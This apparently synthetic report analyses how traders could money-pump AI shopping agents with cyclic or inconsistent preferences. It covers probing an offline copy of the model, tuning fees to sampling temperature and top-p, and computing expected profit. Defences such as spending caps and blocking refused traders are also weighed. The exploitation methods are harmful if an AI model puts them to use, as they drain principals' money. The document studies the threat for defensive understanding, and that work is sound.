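# Randomness in AI agents' transaction choices and its effect on exploiting their preference cycles

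## The question: does randomness protect an agent with a preference cycle?

A transacting AI agent uses a language model to choose what to buy, sell or swap on behalf of someone else, the principal. If the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, another trader can in theory charge it a fee for each swap around this cycle and leave it with the item it started with. But language models are also somewhat random, so an agent may accept an offer once and reject the same offer the next time. It isn't obvious whether this randomness reduces the trader's income or only makes it less steady.

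### Agents that spend money

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an AI agent as a loop. A language model writes text, the surrounding software interprets that text as an action (look up an order, issue a refund), the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes again. Small differences in wording rarely matter in a chat window, but in this loop they can change what the agent buys.

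Such agents have recently gained access to real payment cards. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay at retailers' checkouts, with a security check on every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). For now users can review and approve each purchase with a face scan or fingerprint, but OpenAI plans to let them set spending limits and approve purchases in advance, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* (2026). Walmart already lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from agents so far, and in a survey that Digiday cites, only 31% of consumers said they would be likely to let an agent buy something without a review.

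A person who has to confirm every trade will probably notice a request to pay for something they owned an hour ago. The agents at risk are the ones that trade within a limit without supervision, especially with other traders' software. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of consumer negotiations and identified several ways users can lose money by delegating to them.

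### The cycle and the pump

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that leads back to where it began, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ordinary preferences can form a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of someone who likes sweet coffee but prefers less sugar when the taste is the same. This person can't taste the difference between one lump and two, so prefers one, and can't taste the difference between two and three, so prefers two. But three lumps taste noticeably sweeter than one, so the person prefers three to one.

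A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting position with less money. Suppose an agent manages its principal's hotel booking, and three rooms are available for the same night. Room A is small and central, room C is large and far out, and room B is between them in size and location. When two rooms are close in size, the agent chooses by location, so it picks A over B and B over C. But C is so much larger than A that the agent picks C over A. The agent holds A, always makes the same choice between any two rooms, and meets a trader who charges one dollar per swap.

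| Offer | Answer | Room in hand | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| C in exchange for A, plus $1 | Yes | C | $1 |
| B in exchange for C, plus $1 | Yes | B | $2 |
| A in exchange for B, plus $1 | Yes | A | $3 |

The agent has its old room back but has paid the trader three dollars. The trader again owns B and C, which it needed to start the trades. Since the agent always answers the same way, the second lap goes like the first. A $50 spending cap that covered fees as well as purchases would stop this pump only once the whole $50 was gone, two swaps into the seventeenth lap.

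The example depends on three conditions. The agent must have a market where it can trade back, which an ordinary shop doesn't offer. The fee must be less than the agent would pay to get the room it prefers. And the agent must judge each offer as if it were the only one, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. An agent that handles every offer as a fresh request is myopic in this sense, however well the model could plan, because its input doesn't include the other offers.

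Foresight protects an agent from some pumps but not all. An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can see that the trades end in a loss and stop partway, but Gustafsson also describes a pump that works on agents who look ahead. In the hotel example, the agent starts with room A, and the trader offers to go away and leave it with A for a dollar. If the agent declines, the trader offers B. If it declines that too, it must choose between C and A. A forward-looking agent reasons from the end. It would take C over A at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A minus a dollar. If the agent prefers A to B by more than a dollar, it pays the dollar to keep the room it already had.

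Philosophers use money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. This argument requires the agent to know as much about the set-up as the exploiter does, because losing money to someone better informed doesn't necessarily show irrationality. An exploiter who only wants the three dollars has no reason to respect this condition, and the obvious way to become better informed about a language model is to study another copy of it.

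### Why an exploiter works from a copy

The live agent is the deployed instance that makes binding transactions for a principal. An offline copy is another instance of the same model, which the exploiter can query privately before dealing with the live agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some payoff to run the other player's program and learn what it will do. This option makes very little sense against human traders, who have never had a close equivalent of an offline copy.

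For finding a preference cycle the copy has three practical advantages over the live agent.

A trader looking for a preference cycle among twenty products has 190 pairs to ask about. Asking takes little effort, but a trader who offered all 190 trades to a live agent would have to be ready to honour them, and most would earn nothing.

The copy also keeps no memory between queries. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, and anything it appears to recall comes from its input or from a memory store that the surrounding software maintains. With a fresh input and no memory store, the copy answers the five-hundredth question about A and B with no record of the earlier ones, whereas a human buyer would have become suspicious long before then.

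Finally, the exploiter can reset the copy to any starting point, such as holding A, holding B after losing two dollars, or being in the middle of a negotiation. The live agent passes through each of these positions once, and its record of earlier trades may affect the next one. The model also may not be able to tell a rehearsal from a real trade. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) notes that an AI can be unsure whether it is in a simulation if the simulation is close enough to its usual environment.

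The copy is useful only to the extent that it matches the live agent, though. The live agent's input includes the principal's instructions, stored memory and a list of available tools, and the exploiter may have to guess all of these. The principal has some control over how much the exploiter can learn. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, point out that someone in an adversarial relationship with the other side might withhold details of their agent or obscure its design to make it harder to analyse.

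### Where the randomness comes from

So far the agent has always answered the same way, and real ones often don't. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and at each step it gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, which the software turns into a probability. Randomness gets in from four places:

- Temperature is the number by which the software divides the logits before it draws a token, and a higher value gives the weaker options a better chance.
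- Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the least likely answers drop out altogether.
- Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and since each token of the reasoning can itself be a random draw, two runs may reason their way to different choices.
- Numerical nondeterminism is variation in the logits themselves for the same input, caused by rounding that depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing at the time.

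The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its internal state. Hydari and Iqbal show that two replicas will produce identical text if they have the same weights, input, sampling procedure, generator state and arithmetic. An exploiter who could match all of these would know the live agent's answer before making the offer, and the randomness would not protect the agent. But an exploiter normally can't learn the generator's state or know how busy the server will be, so a copy of the agent gives them only the odds of each answer.

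Randomness here means variation in an agent's choices when the input is exactly the same, so it excludes the effects of changing an offer's price or presentation. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between financial assets and found that moving an option to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Adding a third asset that was plainly worse could also shift the strength of preference between the other two. These effects are systematic, so if a model favours the first option in a list, an exploiter can learn this from the copy and write offers accordingly. This sensitivity to presentation may well be a bigger weakness than any preference cycle.

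### Two answers

One answer is that noise protects the agent because it doesn't reliably repeat the choices that form the cycle. The exploiter has a map of which item the copy chose from each pair, but the live agent may choose differently. It may accept C for A and then refuse B for C, which leaves the trader with one dollar and an unfinished cycle. Some of the choices on the map may also be accidents of a single random draw. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors, using its own random number generator to pick each move with probability one third. An opponent who can foresee the actual draw wins every round, but knowing only the odds gives no advantage.

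The other answer is that noise adds variance to the exploiter's profit but doesn't change its expected value. On this view, the exploiter doesn't need to know what the agent will do on a given occasion, provided the odds favour the trade and there are enough occasions. An example from Kovařík and colleagues also points this way. Alice can lend money to a robot that acts for Bob. She gains $20,000 if it cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. Suppose she has examined the robot and knows how often it cooperates, but not what it will do this time. She will still lend whenever the rate is above 100/120, about 83%, because she then comes out ahead on average.

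Buchanan and Foster give a further reason to take the second answer seriously. They show that temperature sampling is mathematically the same as giving each option a fixed score, adding a random shock to each score, and picking the highest. Temperature sets the size of the shocks, so raising it doesn't change the scores. If A scores higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A in three separate comparisons, that remains true at a higher temperature, but the choices follow the scores less closely.

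Neither answer can be right for every agent. An agent that is nearly indifferent at each step of the loop resembles the rock-paper-scissors robot, while one with a strong preference at each step resembles the robot Alice is happy to lend to. The right answer for a given agent therefore depends on quantities someone could measure.

### Is the cycle real, can it be read offline, and what does it pay?

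When a model's answers vary, "prefers A to B" has to mean something like "chooses A over B more than half the time". A model has a majority cycle if it has three such preferences in a loop: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Randomness can protect a model from exploitation of a cycle only if the model has one in the goods on offer, which has to be checked in each case. One circular set of answers isn't enough to show a majority cycle, because a model with no preferences will sometimes give one by chance. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, asked two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, with the temperature at zero. They found cycles in both, but far fewer in GPT-4. Buchanan and Foster tested newer models on financial assets and found rankings that were consistent or very nearly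 so.

If there is a cycle, the exploiter still has to find it using the copy. With an open-weight model, whose internals anybody can inspect, the exploiter can read the logits for a one-word answer directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. With a proprietary model, the exploiter has to ask the same question many times and estimate the odds from the answers. Noise makes this slower and more expensive, but not impossible. The harder problem may be that the live agent's odds differ from the copy's because its temperature, instructions or servers are different.

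How much a trader earns from the cycle in practice depends on the acceptance probability, which is the chance that the agent accepts a given offer on one occasion, and on what happens after a refusal. If the trader can repeat the offer, a refusal wastes only a little time. The trader loses more if it gets one try per customer or is left with a room nobody wants when the agent refuses partway through the cycle, and a one-dollar fee leaves little to cover that loss.

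## How temperature and top-p turn a choice into a probability

The simplest agent to analyse answers each offer with a single token, A or B, and doesn't write out any reasoning first. The model gives A a logit a and B a logit b. The software divides each logit by the temperature T, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the result, and scales the two numbers so that they add up to one. This is the softmax rule:

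P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(a/T) leaves a formula that depends only on the logit gap, a − b:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when the gap is zero and approaches 0% or 100% as the gap grows in either direction. The absolute size of the logits makes no difference. At temperature 1, an agent picks A 73% of the time whether its logits are 12 and 11 or 2 and 1.

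Converting between temperatures is easiest with odds. The odds of A against B are e^((a − b)/T), so moving from temperature 1 to temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. An option chosen 75% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of 3 to 1. At temperature 2 the odds are √3, or 1.73 to 1, so it is chosen about 63% of the time. At 0.5 the odds are 3², or 9 to 1 (90%), and at 0.2 they are 3⁵, or 243 to 1 (99.6%). The table adds a weaker and a stronger preference.

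| Logit gap | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 1.1 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 2.9 | 81% | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

The same rule applies to longer lists of options. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The agent looks up the order 87% of the time at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. At temperature 2, it takes one of the other three actions more than half the time, but looking up the order is still its most common action.

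### The same rule in economics

The description of temperature sampling as fixed scores plus random shocks, with the highest total winning, comes from the conditional logit, a model of choice that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1972. Buchanan and Foster prove that the two are equivalent if the shocks are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, multiplied by the temperature. (A standard Gumbel shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).)

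With two options the proof is short:

1. A wins if B's shock is smaller than A's shock plus (a − b)/T.
2. If A's shock is s, this happens with probability exp(−e^(−s) × e^(−(a − b)/T)).
3. The overall probability is the average of this over all values of s, weighted by the Gumbel density, e^(−s) × exp(−e^(−s)).
4. Substituting t = e^(−s) turns the average into the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K = 1 + e^(−(a − b)/T).
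5. The integral equals 1/K, which is the logistic formula above.

As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the software can lay the token probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draw one pseudo-random number, and pick the token whose segment contains that number. It doesn't draw Gumbel shocks, but drawing them would give each token the same probability of being picked.

The equivalence makes it clear what a refusal means. The software makes a new draw for every answer, so an agent that turns down an offer it usually accepts hasn't changed its preferences. If the trader repeats the offer and the agent's input is the same, the acceptance probability is the same too. The equivalence also connects language models to decades of work on inferring preferences from noisy choices. (Economists use "logit" for the model of choice probabilities, while in machine learning it means the raw score.)

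### Why temperature can't create or remove a cycle

Dividing a logit gap by a positive temperature never changes the gap's sign. So if an agent making a one-token choice picks A over B more than half the time at one positive temperature, it does so at every positive temperature. The same is true of the other two preferences in a majority cycle, so changing from one positive temperature to another can't create or remove the cycle.

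Suppose the agent with the three hotel rooms follows each step of its cycle 75% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2 it follows each step 63% of the time, so it still has a majority cycle. Likewise, if an agent with a consistent ranking prefers A to B, B to C and A to C at temperature 1, no other temperature will make it pick C over A more than half the time.

The cycle can exist only across separate prompts. Within a single prompt, the model gives each option one number, and a ranking by number can't form a loop, as Buchanan and Foster point out. But the model may score room A differently when the alternative is B than when it is C, so a trader who wants to money-pump the agent offers one swap at a time.

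Raising the temperature is therefore a poor defence. It moves the probability of each choice in the cycle towards 50% but never past it, and it also weakens the agent's sensible preferences. Suppose the agent picks the cheaper of two identical rooms 95% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it picks the more expensive room about 19% of the time, and any hotel profits from this without knowing about the cycle.

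Lowering the temperature makes the agent follow the cycle more reliably. At zero the formula would require dividing by zero, so software usually picks the token with the highest logit instead. An option chosen 51% of the time at temperature 1 is then chosen every time. Temperature doesn't create preferences, except when options are exactly tied. Two tied options each get 50% at any positive temperature, but at zero, according to Hydari and Iqbal, software typically picks whichever token comes first in the model's vocabulary. An indifferent agent might then always choose the option labelled A, and a trader who writes the offers can decide which room gets that label. When two options are nearly tied, small rounding differences can decide the answer.

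### Top-p: noisy below a threshold, certain above it

Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to reach a total of p, and then rescales those probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose p is 0.9 and there are only two options. If the favourite has a 92% probability, it reaches the threshold by itself, so the software drops the other option and the agent picks the favourite every time. If the favourite has an 85% probability, the software keeps both options and the probability stays at 85%. As the preference gets stronger, the favourite's probability climbs to just under 90% and then jumps to 100%.

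Top-p can't reverse a preference between two options, because it never removes the more likely one, but it can make a noisy cycle deterministic. An agent that follows each step of its cycle 92% of the time refuses about one offer in twelve when top-p is 1 (no truncation) and none when top-p is 0.9. If the three steps instead have probabilities of 92%, 92% and 85%, only the last remains uncertain at 0.9. A principal who lowers top-p to prevent odd choices may also remove the refusals that were interrupting a money pump.

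Truncation also breaks the equivalence with McFadden's model, in which the weaker option always has some chance of being chosen. Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 in their experiments for this reason.

When the temperature isn't 1, the result depends on which setting the software applies first. In the standard procedure, as Hydari and Iqbal describe it, temperature comes first and top-p works on the adjusted probabilities. Two cases show how much the order matters at top-p 0.9:

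| Probability at temperature 1 | Temperature | Temperature first | Top-p first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 100% | 94% |
| 92% | 2 | 77% | 100% |

In the first row, temperature 0.5 raises 80% to 94%, which is over the threshold, so the software drops the other option. If top-p were applied first, both options would remain, because 80% is under the threshold. In the second row, temperature 2 lowers 92% to 77% before the cut, so the agent can still choose the weaker option. Applying top-p first would have removed that option.

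When temperature is applied before top-p, a top-p of 0.9 removes the weaker option whenever the logit gap is at least 2.2 times the temperature. At temperature 0.5, this happens in every choice where the agent would pick the stronger option more than 75% of the time at temperature 1. Together, the two settings can therefore make a cycle deterministic when neither would alone. For example, an agent that follows each step 80% of the time at temperature 1 still refuses some offers if the principal changes only the temperature to 0.5 or only top-p to 0.9, but it accepts every offer if the principal changes both.

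### Answers outside the menu and labels with several tokens

The result that temperature can't create or remove a cycle assumes that the agent chooses between exactly two tokens, A and B. But softmax spreads probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so some of it goes to other tokens. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on those other tokens.

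Temperature doesn't change which of A and B is more likely, but it can change whether the more likely one gets more than half of all answers. Suppose that at temperature 1, A has 55%, B has 20%, and a third token that the software can't interpret has 25%. At temperature 2 these become 44%, 26% and 30%, so A is still more likely than B. But if A means accepting an offer and the software treats an uninterpretable answer as a refusal, the agent now turns down the offer more often than it accepts it.

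These extra tokens also affect top-p. Suppose A has 69%, B has 6%, and the other 25% is spread over many unlikely tokens. A then has 92% of the probability on valid answers, but its 69% of the total is below 90%, so a top-p of 0.9 also keeps B.

One label can also correspond to several tokens. The vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "A", "a" and "A" with a space in front. Buchanan and Foster counted seven tokens for A and eight for B in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, and they added up the probabilities for each label. Changing the temperature can then change which label is more likely. Suppose A has one token with a logit of 2, and B has three tokens with logits of 1.5 each. B gets 65% of the probability at temperature 1, but A gets 80% at temperature 0.2.

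An agent that acts through software commands also writes more than one token. Hydari and Iqbal note that a command name such as "lookup_order" is usually several tokens long. If the commands for accepting and declining an offer differ at only one point, and everything before that point is fixed, the one-token analysis applies to the token at that point. It doesn't apply if the agent can reach the same decision through many different texts.

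### Reasoning before the answer

The most important exception is an agent that reasons before it chooses. The probability of choosing A is then an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might produce:

P(A) = sum over all chains of P(chain) × P(A given that chain)

Temperature affects both parts of this formula by changing how often each chain occurs and how strongly the model favors one option at the end of a chain. Together, these changes can alter which option the model is most likely to choose.

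Suppose the hotel agent compares rooms A and C, and its reasoning starts with either size or location. At temperature 1, it starts with size 60% of the time and then picks C, the larger room, with probability 70%. It starts with location the other 40% of the time and then picks C with probability 5%. Its overall probability of picking C is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%, so it prefers A. The table applies other temperatures to both the starting point and the final choice.

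| Temperature | Starts with size | Picks C after size | Picks C after location | Picks C overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 60% | 19% | 42% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 84% | 0.3% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 99% | under 0.01% | 87% |

At temperature 1, the agent chooses A more often because reasoning about location leads to A almost every time, while reasoning about size leads to C only fairly often. Lowering the temperature strengthens the two weaker tendencies, to start with size and then to choose C, so the agent chooses C more often than A.

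Suppose the same agent prefers A to B and B to C at all of these temperatures. At temperature 1 it consistently ranks A first, B second and C third, but at temperature 0.5 it has a majority cycle. A principal who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to get steadier behaviour would therefore create the cycle, though with other numbers the same change could remove one.

So a reasoning agent's preference cycles depend on both the model and its sampling settings. An exploiter who runs the offline copy at a different temperature may find a cycle that the live agent doesn't have, or miss one that it does have.

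Reasoning also makes open weights much less useful to the exploiter. Two logits are enough to calculate the probability of a one-token choice, but the average over chains of reasoning has far too many terms to compute. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of just 20 tokens, and reasoning is usually much longer than that. The exploiter has to run the copy many times and count its answers, just as with a proprietary model.

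Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to single-token answers, and say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons. When they asked four of their models to explain their reasoning first, the bias towards the first option grew in three and reversed in the fourth. This is only indirect evidence about cycles, but it shows that reasoning can change a model's choices systematically, so the logits for a direct answer are an unreliable guide to what an agent will choose if it reasons first.

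### Which settings users can still change

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set the temperature, top-p and random seed freely, but users of the leading proprietary models have less and less control over these settings.

In 2025, Anthropic limited Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to either a temperature or a top-p value, but not both, according to its *Release Notes*. Newer Claude models accept neither. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists both among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports. OpenRouter lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7.

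OpenRouter silently ignores these settings when a user sends them, so the request goes through as if nothing were wrong. A principal who sets the temperature to zero there may think the agent has become deterministic when the setting has had no effect. Anthropic's own interface apparently rejects such requests for Opus 4.7 with an error message, although the source for this is a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

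With OpenAI's models, control over sampling seems to depend on whether the user can turn reasoning off. According to a table in a user thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". Another user post there, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that more models now follow this rule.

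OpenAI offers the "none" reasoning setting on GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also have it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. If the pattern that users describe still holds, a principal can adjust the temperature on the first three models by turning off reasoning, but can't adjust it at all on the other two.

Turning reasoning off doesn't always make the sampling settings adjustable again. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, developers can disable thinking on Claude Opus 5 at effort levels up to "high", but that control is separate from temperature. An agent that answers directly at a fixed temperature still has any preference cycle in its logits, and its principal can't make its choices more or less random.

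A seed sets the starting state of the random number generator, so that repeated requests use the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services offer a seed but promise only to try to produce identical output, because their underlying systems can change. Even a seed that made the output fully repeatable wouldn't protect the agent from an exploiter who knew the seed.

Fixed settings may even help the exploiter. When principals could choose any temperature, an exploiter querying a copy had to guess which one the live agent used. If the provider sets the temperature for everyone, a copy reached through the same service probably samples the same way as the live agent. The exploiter then only has to guess the agent's instructions, memory, tools and, if users can set it, its reasoning effort.

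## Calculating an exploiter's profit from a noisy agent

An exploiter with a good copy of the agent knows roughly how often it will accept each swap. The exploiter's profit then depends on the fee, how the fee affects the agent's acceptance rate, and how much the exploiter loses when the agent refuses. The model below is original to this report and uses illustrative inputs.

### A fixed fee

Suppose the hotel agent answers each offer with a single token. Before any fee, its logits favour the swap by a gap of d. Each dollar of fee reduces the gap by λ, so a fee of f dollars leaves a gap of d − λf. The acceptance probability q is then

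q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − λf)/T))

The trader collects f if the agent accepts and nothing if it refuses, so the expected profit per offer is f × q.

If d is 2 and λ is 1, the swap is worth $2 to the agent. The table compares a fee below that value with a fee above it.

| Temperature | Accepts at $1 | Profit per offer at $1 | Accepts at $3 | Profit per offer at $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | $1.00 | 0% | $0.00 |
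| 0.5 | 88% | $0.88 | 12% | $0.36 |
| 1 | 73% | $0.73 | 27% | $0.81 |
| 2 | 62% | $0.62 | 38% | $1.13 |

With a $1 fee, noise lowers the trader's average income as well as adding variance. But as long as the fee is under $2, the gap is still positive after the fee, so an agent choosing between two tokens accepts more than half the time at any temperature. The trader therefore earns, on average, more than half of what a noiseless agent would pay.

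With a $3 fee, noise instead raises the trader's profit. A noiseless agent would refuse every time because the swap isn't worth $3 to it. A noisy agent sometimes accepts by mistake, and at temperature 2 the trader earns more per offer from those mistakes than from charging the $1 fee.

The model assumes that fees enter the logits linearly, so the tenth dollar counts as much as the first. It also assumes that a refusal only ends the offer, so the trader loses nothing and can make the next offer with the same odds of acceptance.

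The assumption about fees is the weaker one. Buchanan and Foster make a similar assumption when they treat the conversion from utility to logits as constant across prompts. But Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. For example, someone who would pay $10 for one item and $7 for another should be indifferent to exchanging the two for a $3 payment, but the models' answers weren't reliably consistent in this way. A trader therefore can't safely work out λ from one offer and apply it to the next, and should test the copy with the exact fee and wording of the real offer.

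### Letting the trader choose the fee

A trader with a copy can try different fees and keep the most profitable one. In the model, calculus gives the answer directly:

1. The profit per offer is f / (1 + e^((λf − d)/T)).
2. Its derivative is zero when (λf/T − 1) × e^((λf − d)/T) = 1.
3. Writing w for λf/T − 1 turns this into w × e^w = e^(d/T − 1).
4. The solution is w = W(e^(d/T − 1)), where W is the Lambert function, defined as the number w for which w × e^w equals a given value.
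5. The best fee is therefore (T/λ)(1 + w), the agent accepts it with probability w/(1 + w), and the profit per offer is (T/λ) × w.

With d = 2 and λ = 1 as before, the results are:

| Temperature | Best fee | Agent accepts | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Just under $2 | Almost always | $2.00 |
| 0.5 | $1.60 | 69% | $1.10 |
| 1 | $2.00 | 50% | $1.00 |
| 2 | $3.13 | 36% | $1.13 |

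As the temperature rises, the profit falls from the noiseless $2 to a minimum of $1 when the temperature equals d/2, and then starts to rise. So under these assumptions, a trader who is free to set the fee earns at least half the noiseless profit at any temperature.

At high temperatures, the trader charges more than the swap is worth to the agent and profits from the agent's mistakes. If the principal's software rejected any fee above $2, the trader's best profit at temperature 2 would fall from $1.13 to $1.00, and raising the temperature further wouldn't increase it.

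### Losses that don't need a cycle

Some of this profit would exist even without the cycle. An agent that is indifferent between the rooms has a gap of zero and would never pay to swap if its choices had no noise, but with noise it sometimes does. The trader's best fee is then about 1.28T dollars, which the agent accepts 22% of the time, for a profit of 0.28T dollars per offer.

Subtracting this from the profits in the last table leaves the part due to the cycle: $2.00 near temperature zero, then $0.96, $0.72 and $0.58. This part falls as the temperature rises, even where the total profit rises. It levels off at about $0.44 rather than zero only because the trader's prices have no upper limit in the model.

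When the gaps differ from step to step and the trader can repeat each offer until the agent accepts, the trader earns the most by setting fees that make every step equally likely to succeed. The profit formula then holds with d replaced by the average gap around the loop. If an agent gives each room a fixed score, the gaps around any loop average zero, so the agent loses 0.28T per offer, the same as an indifferent agent.

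For example, suppose an agent's logits favour A over B by 1, B over C by 1, and A over C by 2. At temperature 1, the trader's best plan is to pay the agent $0.72 to swap A for C, then charge it $2.28 to swap C for B and another $2.28 to swap B for A. The agent accepts each offer 22% of the time, so a full cycle takes almost 14 offers on average and earns the trader $3.84, or 28 cents per offer.

By the same formula, a trader doesn't always need a majority cycle to profit. Suppose the gaps are 3 for A over B and 3 for B over C, but only 1 for A over C. This agent ranks the rooms consistently, but its gap for A over C is smaller than the sum of the other two. Even without noise, a trader can pay it $1.01 to swap A for C, then charge it $2.99 to swap C for B and another $2.99 to swap B for A, for a profit of $4.97.

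This weakness may matter more for recent models than cycles do. The variation in Buchanan and Foster's tests was mainly in the intensity of preferences, and Ford and colleagues' mismatched payments are also a problem of intensity. Neither study included a pump of this kind, so how much a trader could earn from one is unknown.

### How steady the income is

If the agent accepts each of n independent offers with probability q and pays a fee f each time, the trader's income has a mean of n × f × q and a variance of n × f² × q × (1 − q). At a $1 fee and temperature 1, 100 offers bring in $73 on average, with a standard deviation of $4.40. With the same fee and number of offers, the standard deviation is at most $5, which it reaches when the agent accepts half the time.

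Over 10,000 offers, the exploiter's mean income is about $7,300 and the standard deviation is $44, or 0.6% of the mean, so an exploiter who deals with many agents would hardly notice this kind of noise.

But offers within one session may not be independent, because the agent's earlier answers stay in its input and a refusal may make another refusal more likely. If each session has m offers and any two answers in it have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten offers per session and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the standard deviation for 100 offers rises from $4.40 to $7.40, while the mean stays at $73.

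More sessions still reduce this variation relative to income, because the sessions are independent. A shared cause is a greater risk to the trader. If every pair of offers had a correlation of 0.2, for instance because one provider's update could change all the agents at once, the standard deviation would stay at about 27% of the income however many offers the trader made.

### When a refusal costs something

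So far, a refused offer has cost the trader nothing. Suppose instead that every offer costs the trader c, perhaps for holding a room while the agent decides. The profit per offer is then f × q − c, and the trader breaks even when q = c/f.

With a $1 fee and a cost of 10 cents per offer, the trader breaks even if the agent accepts one offer in ten. If each offer costs 70 cents, the trader makes a small profit at temperature 1, where the agent accepts 73% of the time, but loses money at temperature 2, where it accepts 62%, so the extra noise stops the pump. The agent accepts any fee below the swap's value more than half the time, so noise can stop the pump only when an offer costs more than half the fee. Software offers normally cost far less than that.

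Noise protects the agent much better if trading ends at the first refusal. The average number of swaps before a refusal is q/(1 − q), which equals the odds of acceptance, e^((d − λf)/T). At a $1 fee this is 7.4 swaps at temperature 0.5, 2.7 at temperature 1 and 1.6 at temperature 2, whereas a noiseless agent would keep swapping indefinitely. The exploiter's most profitable fee is then T/λ, and the average income per agent is (T/λ)e^(d/T − 1), or $10.04, $2.72 and $2.00 at those temperatures. A principal can therefore protect the agent more by blocking any trader it has refused than by changing the temperature, though this would also block honest traders who improve their offers.

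A refusal partway through a lap can also leave the trader with the wrong stock. In the hotel example, the trader starts with B and C. If the agent takes C and then refuses B for good, the trader is left with A and B. Suppose the trader makes each offer once, and loses s dollars whenever the lap stops after one or two swaps. The expected profit from the lap is

f(q + q² + q³) − s(q − q³)

At a $1 fee and temperature 1, the exploiter's profit is positive as long as s is below $4.87. The limit is $11.85 at temperature 0.5 and $3.28 at temperature 2. A trader in gift cards, which keep their value, could probably keep s below these limits. A trader left with an empty hotel room for the same night could lose the full price of the room.

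*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a related difficulty. In one example, the agent might first choose any of three options, and whichever it picks, it pays for something it could have had for free. But the exploiter can't predict the choice and may have to hand over an item the agent prefers to the one it started with. Gustafsson concludes that this makes the scheme less profitable for the exploiter and the agent's behaviour less clearly irrational.

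The effect of noise on the loss depends on how the principal monitors the agent. If a $50 spending cap is the only safeguard, the agent loses $50 at any temperature. At a $1 fee, the trader needs 50 offers to empty the budget of a noiseless agent, about 68 at temperature 1 and about 80 at temperature 2. If the principal checks the account after a fixed number of offers, noise reduces the loss, which is proportional to the acceptance probability. Noise may also make the scheme easier to spot, since a log full of refused offers from one trader is suspicious.

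### When the agent's ranking lasts for several trades

The calculations above assume the agent has one fixed set of logit gaps and makes a fresh random error in each answer. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a rational decision-maker's answers can also vary because it holds several consistent orders and uses different ones for different judgments. Chawla, Thompson and Young model language models this way in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026).

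Suppose the agent has three equally likely rankings of the rooms: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The fee is too small to change any of them. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the agent makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. Its majority choices therefore form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. In 1785, Condorcet found the same pattern among voters.

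If the agent draws a new ranking for every trade, it accepts two offers in three. The trader needs 4.5 offers per lap on average and can go on for as long as the money lasts. If the agent draws one ranking and keeps it for the whole episode, the result is very different:

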